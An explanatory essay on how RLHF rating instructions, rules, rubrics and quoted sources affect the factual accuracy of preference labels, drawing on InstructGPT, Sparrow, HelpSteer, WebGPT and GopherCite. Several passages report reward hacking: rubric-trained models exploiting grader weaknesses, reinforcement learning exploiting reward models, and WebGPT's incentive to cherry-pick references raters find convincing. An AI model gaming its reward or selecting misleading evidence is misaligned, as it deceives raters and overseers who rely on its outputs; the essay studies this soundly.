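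It may not have depended on preference labels at all. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the blog post that announced the models in January 2022, also gives figures for a model that had learned only by imitating the contractors' written answers:

| Measure | GPT-3 | Imitation only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up information on customers' prompts (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
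| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

The imitation-only model made up information 7.8% of the time, far less often than GPT-3. That is less than half InstructGPT's rate, whether one uses the paper's figure of 21% or the post's lower figure. So imitation alone could account for the whole improvement over GPT-3, and preference training seems to have undone part of it.

This is what one might expect if raters preferred fuller responses and let an invented detail pass, as instructions that rank helpfulness first would allow. But raters may also have missed the inventions, or reinforcement learning may have exploited weaknesses in the reward model that had little to do with the instructions. One could test whether the ranking matters by having raters label the same responses under both orders and training a model on each set of labels. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that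 the effect of different instructions on labels and models needed more study.

The pattern is reversed on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that can lead models to repeat popular misconceptions. Imitation did not improve the score, while preference training doubled it. Preference labels can evidently accompany more truthful answers even when the instructions rank helpfulness above truthfulness. Part of the gain may come from the instruction to reward epistemic humility, because a cautious answer is less likely to repeat a misconception.

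The hallucination figures also cover only closed-domain prompts, which were about 12% of the test prompts, so they don't measure how often InstructGPT made things up on the rest. For most of those, raters had no text to compare the response with.

Raters may also not have followed the written order exactly. According to OpenAI, researchers guided them through written instructions, feedback on specific examples, and informal conversations. A rater who hears in the chat room that a certain invented fact should have lowered a response's ranking will probably remember that better than a sentence about priorities.

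### Instructions at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic took a looser approach. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowd-workers talked to a model and, at each turn, chose the "more helpful and honest" of two responses. The researchers largely let crowd-workers decide what counted as helpful, but explicitly told them that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only responses that were both helpful and honest. The researchers presumed that these instructions were why their models became somewhat more honest.

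Anthropic collected its harmlessness labels separately from its helpfulness labels. *Constitutional AI* (2022) explains that crowd-workers deliberately wrote prompts likely to draw out harmful responses for the harmlessness data. Separate labels spare raters one of the hardest parts of the InstructGPT instructions, which is weighing helpfulness against harm in a single label. The developer can set that balance later, when combining the two datasets. Honesty had no separate dataset and remained part of the helpfulness judgment.

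If a false answer counts as unhelpful, the rater doesn't have to rank the two criteria, and in the acetaminophen example this gives the right result. But the word "lying" suggests an intention to deceive, so a crowd-worker looking for lies may overlook a mistake in an answer that sounds sincere. The researchers assessed crowd-workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, because this was easy to judge. People who write good conversations may also be good at catching false claims, but the assessment didn't measure that.

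This process produced decent labels. Sharma and colleagues found that raters in hh-rlhf tended to prefer truthful responses, but also responses that agreed with the user. It is hard to say whether stricter instructions would have changed the balance, because there is no second set of labels for the same responses.

Meta also separated helpfulness from safety. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's chat models of that name, describes one reward model for each, and neither was specifically for truthfulness. A wrong date for a battle would presumably count against a response's helpfulness, since it hardly makes the response unsafe. A wrong drug dose could count against helpfulness or safety.

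Llama 2's raters also recorded how strongly they preferred a response, on a scale of four grades. The reward models predicted strong preferences much better than weak ones. On one of Meta's test sets, the helpfulness reward model's accuracy was:

| Rater's grade | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 89.9% |
| Better | 73.2% |
| Slightly better | 63.8% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.5% |

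Grading how much better one response is could help with correctness. A rater who finds a serious error can mark the other response as significantly better, and the developer can give that label more influence in training. An ordinary comparison records a fatal dose and a clumsy sentence the same way. But the grade reflects how large the difference seemed to the rater. A rater who misses the error may mark a polished falsehood as significantly better, and a developer who gives strong preferences more influence will then overweight a wrong label. The 89.9% figure doesn't distinguish these cases, because it measures how well the reward model predicts raters, who can be confidently wrong. The higher agreement among raters on clearly different pairs has the same limitation.

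### From short instructions to the Model Spec

OpenAI now publishes a much broader statement of how it wants its models to behave, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major update to it, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as the company's formal framework for model behavior.

A document like this could make rating more consistent. For example, raters deciding whether a response should correct a user's false premise do better with an agreed answer than with a ranking of three criteria. The document could also make training and evaluation consistent with each other, whereas InstructGPT ranked the criteria differently for each. But a standard for responses doesn't give raters a way to check them. If the standard is that a response should be accurate, a rater who reads that the acetaminophen limit is 5 grams still has to find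 out whether that is true.

### What an order of priorities can change

The case for ranking truthfulness first is that raters otherwise trade it away. The wedding-dress example suggests that this can happen even when the evidence is on the screen. The case against relying on it is that raters can penalize only the errors they find. Rewriting the formula for label accuracy makes it possible to compare the two:

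A = s + dw(1 − s)

Suppose a truth-first instruction raises w from 0.5 to 1, and s (style luck) is 0.3 because the incorrect response is usually better written. If raters have the source text and find 90% of errors, accuracy rises from 0.62 to 0.93. If the errors concern specialist facts and raters find 10% of them, accuracy rises from 0.34 to 0.37. The gain is about nine times as large in the first case because it is proportional to d, the share of errors that raters find.

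An accident in Ziegler and colleagues' work shows how well an instruction can work when the fault is easy to see. In a separate task, raters chose the happiest continuation of a story, and the researchers told them to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers were asleep, so the model trained toward whatever raters liked least. It soon wrote only sexually explicit text, whatever the story's opening, which shows how thoroughly the training had picked up the raters' rule. Anyone can tell whether a passage is explicit by reading it, so d was close to 1, but reading a statement about a drug doesn't reveal whether it is false in the same way.

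When raters can't check whether a response is correct, a truth-first order may lead them to rely on signs of truthfulness, such as a reference, a precise number or a cautious tone. This raises s in the formula if careful-looking responses are more often correct, and lowers it if they aren't. InstructGPT's tendency to hedge may be an example of this effect, since hedging is easy to see and reward, but raters need to know the subject to tell whether the doubt is justified.

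Defenders of written instructions can reply that instructions can do more than set an order of priorities. They can also tell raters to check, and how, which raises d. Stiennon and colleagues did this in two ways. One was to have raters write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post. The researchers found that this brought out ambiguities a rater might miss after reading the post, when it is easy to fill in what the summary leaves out.

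The other was a detailed accuracy scale, which raters used when scoring summaries separately from the main comparisons. Raters were to look for statements that weren't in the post, people who had been mixed up, and misleading implications. A summary with any unsupported statement, however small, could get at most 5 out of 7. Besides giving raters a list of errors to look for, the scale prevents them from forgiving a small error because the rest is good, so it probably raises w as well. DeepMind went further with its chatbot Sparrow, writing specific rules for it.

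Instructions can also raise d by telling raters to skip pairs they can't judge, as InstructGPT's instructions generally did. Suppose raters find 60% of errors on half the prompts and 10% on the other half. If they skip the second half, the average detection rate rises from 35% to 60%. The labels improve, but the model will still get questions on the subjects raters skipped, and the reward model will have to score those answers without training on labels for similar ones.

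Bad instructions can also lower d. Sharma and colleagues banned looking things up, which suited their experiment on unaided judgment but would be a strange rule for collecting training data.

Raters will follow an instruction to check claims only if the terms of their job give them time to do so. Ziegler and colleagues pointed out that raters who mainly look for copied text can work quickly. If a company pays per label, a careful rater earns less per hour than a careless one. Stiennon and colleagues removed this incentive to rush by paying raters by the hour. But raters also had to maintain a minimum speed to stay on the project, which still put some limit on how long they could spend on a doubtful claim.

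Raters also need something to check the response against. Summaries are unusually easy to check because the source is short and on the screen. With InstructGPT's prompts, raters more often had to rely on their own knowledge. Telling them to check the acetaminophen limit would help only if they had a reliable source for it.

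## Rules and separate ratings for correctness

A preference label records only the rater's final choice. A developer can instead ask raters narrower questions, such as whether a response breaks a specific rule or how accurate it is on a scale from 0 to 4, and combine the answers with a formula.

Separate ratings let the developer, rather than the rater, set the error weight, w. A rater who marks the acetaminophen answer as thorough but inaccurate records both judgments, and the developer can decide which should count for more. A narrow question about accuracy, like the scale that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries, may also raise the detection rate, d.

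### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind's Sparrow, a chatbot for answering factual questions, had 23 rules. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, kept them short so that a rater could understand each one on its own. Twelve concern harm, including threats, stereotypes and pretending to be human. Four concern helpfulness, such as staying on topic. The other seven are meant to make Sparrow correct:

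| Rule | What the rater has to judge | Can the rater tell by reading? |
|---|---|---|
| No real-world actions | Whether Sparrow claims to have done something like send an email | Yes |
| No assumptions about the user | Whether the conversation supports what Sparrow says about the user | Yes |
| No medical, legal or financial advice (three rules) | Whether Sparrow gives advice or only general information | Usually |
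| No conspiracy theories | Whether Sparrow endorses a view that people commonly consider one | Usually, with some general knowledge |
| Be plausible | Whether a statement could be true | Only if it is obviously false |

None of these rules requires a statement to be true. The closest is "be plausible", which forbids only obviously false statements. To most raters, a daily limit of 5 grams of acetaminophen is as plausible as the correct limit of 4. The rule against medical advice could apply equally to either figure.

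This was partly deliberate, since Glaese and colleagues wrote the correctness rules to cover false statements that raters might otherwise let pass, such as a claim to have taken an action in the real world. They relied mainly on quoted web sources to keep ordinary facts accurate.

Raters did two jobs. In one, they chose the best of several responses, as in other projects. In the other, called adversarial probing, a rater saw a single rule and tried to get Sparrow to break it in conversation. The rater then used a five-point scale, from "definitely break" to "definitely follow", to record whether Sparrow had broken the rule. The researchers collected 14,576 of these adversarial conversations.

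Probing is a good way to gather examples of rare faults, and raters who set out to cause a fault know what to look for. It works less well for the rule "be plausible", because a rater who leads the model into a subtle mistake about tax law without recognizing it will report that the model followed the rule.

### Combining preferences with rules

Glaese and colleagues trained one reward model on the preferences and another on the rule judgments. The rule model reads a conversation together with the text of one rule and estimates the probability that Sparrow followed it. To choose among several candidate responses, the researchers combined the two models' outputs:

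score = exp(r) / (exp(r) + exp(m)) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here r is the response's preference score, m is the average preference score, and each p is the probability that the response follows one of the n rules. The first part is the Bradley-Terry chance that raters would prefer this response to an average one. The second part is the geometric mean of the rule probabilities.

With 23 rules, breaking one lowers a response's score only slightly. Suppose a response almost certainly breaks one rule (p = 0.1) and certainly follows the other 22. The geometric mean is 0.1^(1/23), or 0.90, so the response loses about a tenth of its score. A lead of 0.21 points in preference score makes up for that. The formula thus lets a popular response win despite a clear violation, much as a rater might, but a developer can see the tradeoff in the formula and change it without collecting new labels.

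For reinforcement learning, the researchers rescaled the preference score and the average of the rule scores, added them, and subtracted a small penalty for length. When they trained on preferences alone, raters liked the responses much more, but the model broke the rules more often. Many of the raters who supplied the preferences had never worked on the rules and may have chosen rule-breaking responses without knowing it.

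Across 18 rules, Sparrow with both rewards broke the targeted rule in 8% of adversarial conversations. Training reduced violations of most rules, but not those on medical advice, legal advice, stereotypes, microaggressions and insults. Glaese and colleagues suggest that they had too little data for these five rules, and that Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support its medical answers.

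The 8% measures how often Sparrow broke the rules, not how often it was wrong. A plausible false answer breaks no rule, so a model can mostly follow the rules and still be wrong fairly often. To estimate how often Sparrow was right, the researchers fact-checked a small sample of ordinary conversations themselves and judged around 80% of its answers true or mostly true.

### Specific rules and general ones

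Glaese and colleagues tested whether a list of specific rules works better than one broad question for judging harm. They collected 1,078 conversations in which raters tried to make the model break either one specific rule or a general rule against harmful statements. Other raters then judged all the conversations against every rule. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.53 on whether any specific rule had been broken and 0.37 on whether the general rule had been broken. Values of 0 and 1 mean the same on this measure as on Cohen's kappa.

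A classifier that judged one rule at a time also learned more from the same labels than one that only predicted whether a conversation broke any rule. Given a conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, the first classifier ranked them correctly 85% of the time and the second 77%. With half the data, the figures were 81% and 69%.

The general rule was still useful because it revealed gaps in the list. Of 566 conversations in which raters probed it, at least 19 contained a harm that no specific rule covered, and all of these involved either misinformation or hazardous information. The list was incomplete in an area close to correctness, although the researchers had never meant it to be exhaustive. Adding rules also gives raters more to remember, and the researchers never asked a rater to keep more than five in mind at once.

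### Scores for correctness

NVIDIA had raters score correctness directly for its HelpSteer datasets. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 contractors rate responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, producing 37,120 rated responses. They defined correctness as including all pertinent facts without errors, so a response with no errors can still lose points for leaving something out. The score therefore combines accuracy with coverage, which raters of summaries sometimes had to trade off against each other.

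Correctness had a correlation of 0.85 with helpfulness, compared with 0.63 for coherence and 0.26 for verbosity. Correctness alone accounted for 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness (the square of the correlation). All four attributes together accounted for 73.0%, so the other three added almost nothing beyond correctness.

That dataset had one rater per response. For its successor, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, used at least three. They also removed prompts containing code, because the raters weren't programmers. Agreement, measured with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more, started low and rose as the researchers clarified the guidelines and filtered the ratings:

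| Stage | Correctness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.472 | 0.465 |
| After improvements | 0.715 | 0.706 |
| After final filtering | 0.793 | 0.791 |

Raters agreed barely more about whether a response was correct than about whether it was helpful, even though correctness is closer to a matter of fact.

Some of the rise in agreement comes from discarding ratings. The researchers collected up to five ratings per response and kept the three that agreed most, and the vendor removed raters who often disagreed with others. About half of the ratings were left out of the dataset. This is a sensible way to remove careless ratings, but it can also remove correct ones. Suppose five raters each have a 20% chance of finding an error. At least one of them will find it 67% of the time, but at least three will find it only 6% of the time. In the 61% of cases where only one or two raters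 find the error, keeping the three most similar scores tends to discard theirs.

In HelpSteer2, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose to 0.94, while the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell to 0.06. Wang and colleagues say factual accuracy mattered more because nearly all the responses were now coherent. If they are right, raters weigh correctness heavily even when judging overall helpfulness. But correctness and helpfulness would also be highly correlated if raters formed a single impression of each response and gave it similar marks for everything.

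A separate score that nearly duplicates the overall score can't add much. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models on RewardBench, which tests whether they score the better of two responses higher. A model trained only on helpfulness scores got 93.0, and one trained on all five attributes got 92.4. On math and coding problems, where one response was correct and the other wasn't, they got 95.8 and 95.1.

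### Written reasons

The same project went back to comparing responses, but had raters justify their choices in writing. Raters scored each response separately, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, though they could reject both responses as invalid. The researchers wanted raters to look more closely at small differences.

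Raw agreement on these preferences was 0.489, about the same as for the first HelpSteer2 scores. It reached 0.878 after the researchers kept the three most similar ratings for each pair, dropped pairs where even those three differed widely, and dropped another 22% that had no clear winner.

The justifications did not improve the reward model. A model trained to write a justification before its verdict scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while one trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0. The justifications are mainly useful as a record of what raters thought they were judging. In NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), 49.4% of justifications contained a word associated with correctness, such as "accurate", and 31.2% contained one associated with verbosity. This suggests that raters were thinking about correctness about half the time, though it doesn't show that they checked anything.

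### Assertive responses

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether raters can judge accuracy separately from style. One group of crowd-workers marked responses for specific errors, including factual ones, and another group rated overall quality from 1 to 5. The responses were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

In the first experiment, which covered 900 responses, factual errors lowered the overall rating much less than refusals to answer did. The researchers also included responses that the same model had written for a different prompt. These should have lost marks for relevance but not for factual accuracy, since answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. The instructions told crowd-workers to judge facts regardless of the request, but the workers still marked the misplaced responses as factually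 wrong more often. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an overall impression first and then see errors that fit it. The same habit could explain some of the near-perfect correlation in HelpSteer2.

In the second experiment, they used hidden instructions to make models write in different styles. One told the model to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another told it to be authoritative and persuasive. Crowd-workers marked errors in 1,500 responses, and the researchers checked a subset of 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates. Leaving out refusals, the shares of responses with factual errors were:

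| Style | According to crowd-workers | According to the researchers | Crowd-workers' rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The assertive responses contained the most errors and the cautious ones the fewest, perhaps because the cautious ones were shorter and made fewer claims. Crowd-workers rated their factuality in the reverse order. A developer who used these separate factuality ratings as a reward would have trained the model to sound confident.

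The last column gives a rough ceiling on d. Crowd-workers found 57% of the faulty cautious responses and 9% of the faulty assertive ones if every response they flagged really had an error. Any false alarms would make the true rates lower. Even with w at 1 and s at 0.5, these detection rates give label accuracies of 0.785 and 0.545. The gap between 57% and 9% is very large, but the exact figures are uncertain because the 300 responses covered five styles, with only about 60 per style, and the researchers knew what they were testing.

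The instructions were sound on paper. They asked about factual accuracy separately and told crowd-workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But crowd-workers were paid £0.60 to check two responses for seven kinds of error each. At the median pay of over £13 an hour, this works out to less than three minutes per pair, which leaves little time for searching. Better-paid raters with more time might have done better, and Hosking and colleagues recommend using trained raters with suitable incentives.

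One benefit of separate questions was that crowd-workers who looked for specific errors first gave overall ratings that followed those errors more closely than the ratings from the group that only rated quality. In the formula, this is an increase in w. Asking raters for their reasons probably wouldn't reveal the effect of style, though, because they may not be aware of it. Hosking and colleagues doubt that such introspection can fully expose raters' biases.

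### Checking one claim at a time

Style is less likely to mislead raters when they judge a single claim. For example, "The Commodore 64 came out in 1982" sounds much the same whether it came from a confident response or a hesitant one. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, built a factuality reward on this basis, using a model in place of human raters.

They first have a language model sort prompts by whether they call for facts. A request for a brief history of coffee does, but a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon doesn't. Without this step, a factuality reward would penalize the story for being made up. They found that the sorting was key to the method's success.

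For each fact-based prompt, the model being trained writes several responses. The factuality reward model splits each response into individual claims, checks them against retrieved text, and calculates the share that are correct. The response with the highest share becomes the preferred response in a new pair, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected response. The researchers discard the pair if the two responses differ too much in how well they follow the prompt. They then train on the remaining pairs alongside ordinary preference pairs, which a model also labeled.

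The full method raised accuracy on biographies by 5.6 points on FActScore, an automatic measure of the share of correct claims, compared with the ordinary pairs and standard imitation training alone. General quality didn't suffer, as an AI rater preferred the full method's responses to the standard model's 51.2% of the time. The gain in accuracy may be somewhat overstated, since FActScore checks claims much as the reward does and could miss the same errors.

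Rewarding the share of correct claims also favors saying less. A biography with three claims, all true, scores higher than one with 19 true claims out of 20. Lin and colleagues found that their models gave less detail on unfamiliar subjects. A user may want less detail from a model that doesn't know much about someone, but that is a different goal from a full and accurate answer.

An earlier experiment in the same paper shows that training on mostly correct preference labels can make a model less accurate. The researchers had a small model write biographies with and without retrieved documents. The biographies written with documents were more accurate, with a FActScore of 55.4 compared with 39.1, so a label preferring them would usually be right. But training on those preferences lowered the model's score from 35.7 to 23.5 and raised the number of errors per biography from 23.7 to 34.9. When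 the researchers instead trained the model on accuracy rankings of biographies it had written without documents, its score rose from 37.9 to 41.6. They attribute the earlier drop to training that pushed the model to state facts it had never learned, which it made up when it had no documents.

### Criteria written for one prompt

Sparrow's rules apply to every conversation, so they can't include details specific to one question, such as the daily limit for acetaminophen, but a list of criteria written for a single prompt can. An expert writes down what a good answer must contain, and a rater without that expertise can then check for it. For example, physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 for testing chatbots.

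Developers now train on such lists, usually called rubrics. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes one such method, Rubrics as Rewards by Gunjal and colleagues, as a way to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks. In the usual recipe, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) sets it out, a language model judges whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the formula:

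reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria that apply) / (sum of all positive weights)

The result can't go below 0 or above 1. Criteria for things a response should avoid have negative weights. The result scores a single response, but a developer can turn two scores into a preference label by preferring the response with the higher score.

Here is an invented rubric for the acetaminophen question. Response A is the detailed one with the wrong limit, and response B gives the correct limit and little else.

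| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the daily maximum as 4 grams | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains how long to wait between doses | 3 | Yes | No |
| Names other products that contain the drug | 3 | Yes | No |
| Lists signs of an overdose | 2 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 8/13 = 0.62 | 5/13 = 0.38 |

The grader needs no knowledge of medicine to see that A has the wrong limit, so d is close to 1 for this error. A still wins because it makes up the lost points on easier criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* identifies this as a weakness that training can exploit. The rubric's writer can prevent it here by adding a penalty of 6 for stating too high a limit, which cuts A's reward to 0.15. The writer can also group criteria so that a response earns the points only if it meets every criterion in the group. As with InstructGPT's order of priorities, someone has to decide in advance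 how much an error should count.

Errors that nobody listed are harder to deal with. If a response meets all four criteria and then adds that drinking alcohol makes the drug safer, it still earns the full reward. An expert can list the facts a good answer needs, but can't list every false statement a model might add.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this kind of failure in practice. After training on rubrics, a model beat its earlier version when strong AI judges applied the rubric, but lost when the same class of judges compared overall quality without it. The paper attributes this mainly to rubrics that reward completeness more directly than they penalize long-windedness, irrelevance and factual drift. A more accurate grader fixes only the cases where the grader misapplies a criterion. The comparison without a rubric isn't ground truth, because AI judges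 have their own biases about style. However, a bias toward long answers would have favored the trained model, which lost.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to learn a template that satisfies every item. This doesn't help with the claim about alcohol, since no item mentions it. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in the rubric before training, and *MetaRubric* revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors. Revision could add an item about alcohol, but only after a person or a model reads the response and recognizes that the claim is false.

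## Quoted sources and web search

A rater who doesn't know the daily limit for acetaminophen needs somewhere to look it up. Developers have used three methods: having the model quote its sources, so that the rater only has to compare each claim with a quotation; having raters search the web themselves; and requiring raters to write down the passage that settles each claim. All three are meant to raise the detection rate, d, but they don't expose the same errors.

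### WebGPT's references

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by browsing the web as text. The model could search with Bing, follow links, scroll, and quote extracts from a page. The system stored each extract with the page's title and domain name. The model then wrote a paragraph-length answer from the extracts. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a dataset taken from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

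The extracts were there for the raters as much as for the model. The researchers thought that checking an arbitrary claim from scratch was too difficult and subjective, while checking it against a set of sources was much easier. They therefore did not require contractors to do any research of their own. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. To compare two answers, a contractor would:

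1. read the question, and flag it if it made no sense
2. read the first answer and its references
3. rate how trustworthy each reference was, if the answer relied on it
4. mark how well supported and how relevant each claim was
5. do the same for the second answer
6. compare the answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence
7. say which answer was more useful overall

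For the last step, the researchers told contractors to use their judgment but gave them a rough order of priority. Contractors were to consider first whether an answer contained unsupported information, ahead of whether it addressed the core question. InstructGPT's contractors had put helpfulness first when labeling training data, so an unsupported claim probably carried a higher error weight, w, under WebGPT's instructions than under InstructGPT's.

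For most of the project, the researchers required the full procedure from contractors for only a tenth of comparisons and just the final rating for the rest. Even so, a comparison took about ten minutes on average. Only the final rating was used in training. The researchers also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings, but this did not make it significantly better at predicting contractors' choices.

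Nakano and colleagues expected judgments of whether sources support a claim to be less noisy than judgments of whether the claim is true. Their contractors agreed 73% of the time, counting half an agreement when one called a tie and the other chose an answer. InstructGPT's raters agreed 72.6% of the time without any references. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but there is no sign of a large gain in consistency.

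The strongest version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one its reward model scored highest. Contractors preferred its answers to those written by people using the same browser 56% of the time, with ties counted as half. They compared answers by the same procedure used to produce the training labels, so this figure mainly shows that the model had learned to meet the standard it was trained on. It doesn't measure how many of the model's claims were true. The researchers did not directly test how often WebGPT invented facts on ELI5, because they found that contractors had trouble spotting subtle inventions.

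TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions, is a more independent test. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. The labels explain only part of the improvement over GPT-3, because the model also had web access and had learned to browse by imitating people. Nakano and colleagues credit Bing's filtering of search results and their own instructions to prefer reliable sources.

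### GopherCite's quotations

DeepMind gave raters much less to read. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained GopherCite to answer a question and support the answer with a single quotation. The system passed the question to Google Search and gave the model text from the resulting pages. It could also restrict the model's output so that the quotation matched the page word for word.

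Raters saw the answer in a blue box and the quotation in a gray box, with the title of the page but not its address. The researchers told them to use only what was in the app, not to search Google, and to assume that Wikipedia was always correct. For each answer, raters decided two things:

- whether it was plausible, meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply to the question
- whether it was supported, meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true

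Raters had to prefer an answer that passed both tests over one that didn't. Otherwise they used their own judgment, and could consider which answer was more helpful, quicker to read or more fluent. The researchers collected training labels only from raters who had agreed with them at least 85% of the time on a trial set. In the first round, 24 of 100 candidates met that standard.

Did these raters really check the quotations? One of the paper's experiments is a good test of this, although the researchers ran it to get baselines for their model. They took factual questions from a dataset called Natural Questions, along with the dataset's own answers, and changed only the quotation beside each answer:

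| Quotation shown with the dataset's answer | Rated plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| Passage chosen by the dataset's annotators | 83.5% |
| Sentence closest in wording to the question and answer | 51.3% |
| First sentence of the Wikipedia article | 19.1% |
| Random sentence from the article | 3.5% |

The answer was the same in every row, so the raters must have been responding to the quotation. A bad quotation changed the verdict, so their judgments of support were judgments of outcome. They also rejected a great many correct answers that the quotation didn't support, as they were supposed to.

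Raters judged 80% of GopherCite's own answers to 115 of these questions plausible and supported, and 67% of its answers to 121 questions from ELI5. When GopherCite declined to answer the roughly 30% of questions on which the reward model scored its best answer lowest, those figures rose to about 90% and 80% for the remaining questions.

Sparrow's raters could also see web text beside a response. GopherCite had the pages as input from the start but wrote its answer before the quotation. Glaese and colleagues instead had Sparrow write a search query, gave it a page title and a shortened fragment of the page from Google's results, and then had it write its response. The interface could display the same fragment as supporting evidence. Sparrow's order makes it harder to choose a quotation to fit a finished answer, but the model still writes the query used to find the evidence.

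### Red Bull gives you wings

A claim counts as supported if a cited passage backs it, even if the claim is false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the drink that said "Red Bull's slogan is 'it gives you wings'." Raters marked the answer plausible and supported. The quotation is genuine and the page is right about the slogan, but the answer is false because the slogan isn't literally true.

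Examples from the same paper show that support and truth can come apart in both directions:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | People use all of their brain (quotes an article that debunks the 10% myth) | Red Bull gives you wings |
| Not supported | Castleford is the town on the River Aire with a rugby league team (the quotation mentions only the team) | The lines on your palm mean "you are a heartless pig" (quotes a joke article) |

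Menick and colleagues had raters judge GopherCite's TruthfulQA answers for support and, in a separate task, for truth. Raters who saw the quotations found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported. Raters who saw the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers instead of the quotations judged only 22.4% truthful. Even if every truthful answer was also supported, at least 36.9% of all the answers were supported but untrue. This means that at least about 48% of the untruthful answers passed the support check. TruthfulQA questions are designed to elicit false answers, and the check would presumably work better on ordinary questions.

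Training GopherCite to quote sources did not make it more truthful on this benchmark. The original Gopher model gave truthful answers 31.0% of the time, but some of those answers were evasive. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative was almost the same before training (21.2%) and after (22.2%).

The instructions should have prevented the Red Bull verdict. They told raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false, and the raters' comments suggest that they saw the problem. An error that a rater notices and lets through lowers w, not d. Menick and colleagues point out that their training data hadn't dealt with cases like this. They also think the format encourages such verdicts. It is hard to find a page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model that must quote something has little to quote for the true answer, while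 the slogan at least looks like evidence for the false one.

WebGPT did much better on the same benchmark, with 54% of its answers both true and informative. This may be partly because its raters accepted common knowledge without a reference. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, WebGPT replied that you might cut yourself. WebGPT could also draw on several pages, and its raters judged how trustworthy those pages were. The two projects used different models and raters, so the results don't show which of these differences mattered.

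### From a good source to a true claim

The case for judging support runs roughly like this:

1. What a good source states is true.
2. The quotation is faithful to the source.
3. So the claim is true.

The first premise is doubtful because raters can't always recognize a good source. GopherCite used whatever pages Google returned, and its raters didn't see the pages' addresses. WebGPT's raters assessed the trustworthiness of sources, but the model still relied on an unreliable one for a TruthfulQA question, answering that you can make a wish come true "by the power of thought". Menick and colleagues object to using only approved sources because even Wikipedia contains errors and no approved list would cover every claim people want to check.

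Software can guarantee part of the second premise, that the quoted words appear on the page, so raters don't have to worry that the model invented them. But a word-for-word quotation can still mislead if the sentence before it says "Critics falsely claim that". GopherCite's raters couldn't see that sentence unless the model had quoted it. Its reward model was also given only the quotation. The researchers wanted the reward model to have the same information as a person using the system, but as a result neither it nor the raters could penalize a quotation taken out of context.

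The argument also needs a step that isn't on the list, from the quotation to the claim. Red Bull's slogan is "it gives you wings", and GopherCite quoted it accurately, so both premises hold, but the conclusion fails because a slogan doesn't establish what the drink does. GopherCite made the same mistake when it used a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451* to answer that firemen burn houses containing controversial books. Raters can check this step more easily than the others because everything they need is on the screen. According to Nakano and colleagues, WebGPT's remaining errors on ELI5 were also mostly of this type, made when paraphrasing or combining sources.

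Selective quotation is harder to catch. Suppose five studies test a supplement, and only one finds a benefit. A model that quotes that study accurately gives the rater a respectable source and a relevant passage. But the supplement probably doesn't work, and the rater has no way to know about the other four studies.

A quotation can be almost worthless as evidence if the model searched many pages to find it. Suppose any given page has a 40% chance of containing a passage that seems to support a true claim, but only a 5% chance for a false one. A supporting passage on a randomly chosen page is strong evidence, because it is eight times as likely when the claim is true. But if the model searches 50 such pages and shows the rater the best passage it finds, it will have one for nearly every true claim and for 92% of false claims (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The rater sees the same kind of passage, but it is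 now only about 1.1 times as likely to appear when the claim is true.

The calculation wrongly treats pages as independent, but it gets the direction of the effect in these systems right. WebGPT could take up to 100 browsing actions per answer, and the reward model then chose the best of 64 answers. Nakano and colleagues admit that their procedure gives models an incentive to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing". They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept whatever a question assumed, and expected it to get worse as models became more capable. Both teams suggest using a second model to look for evidence against the claim.

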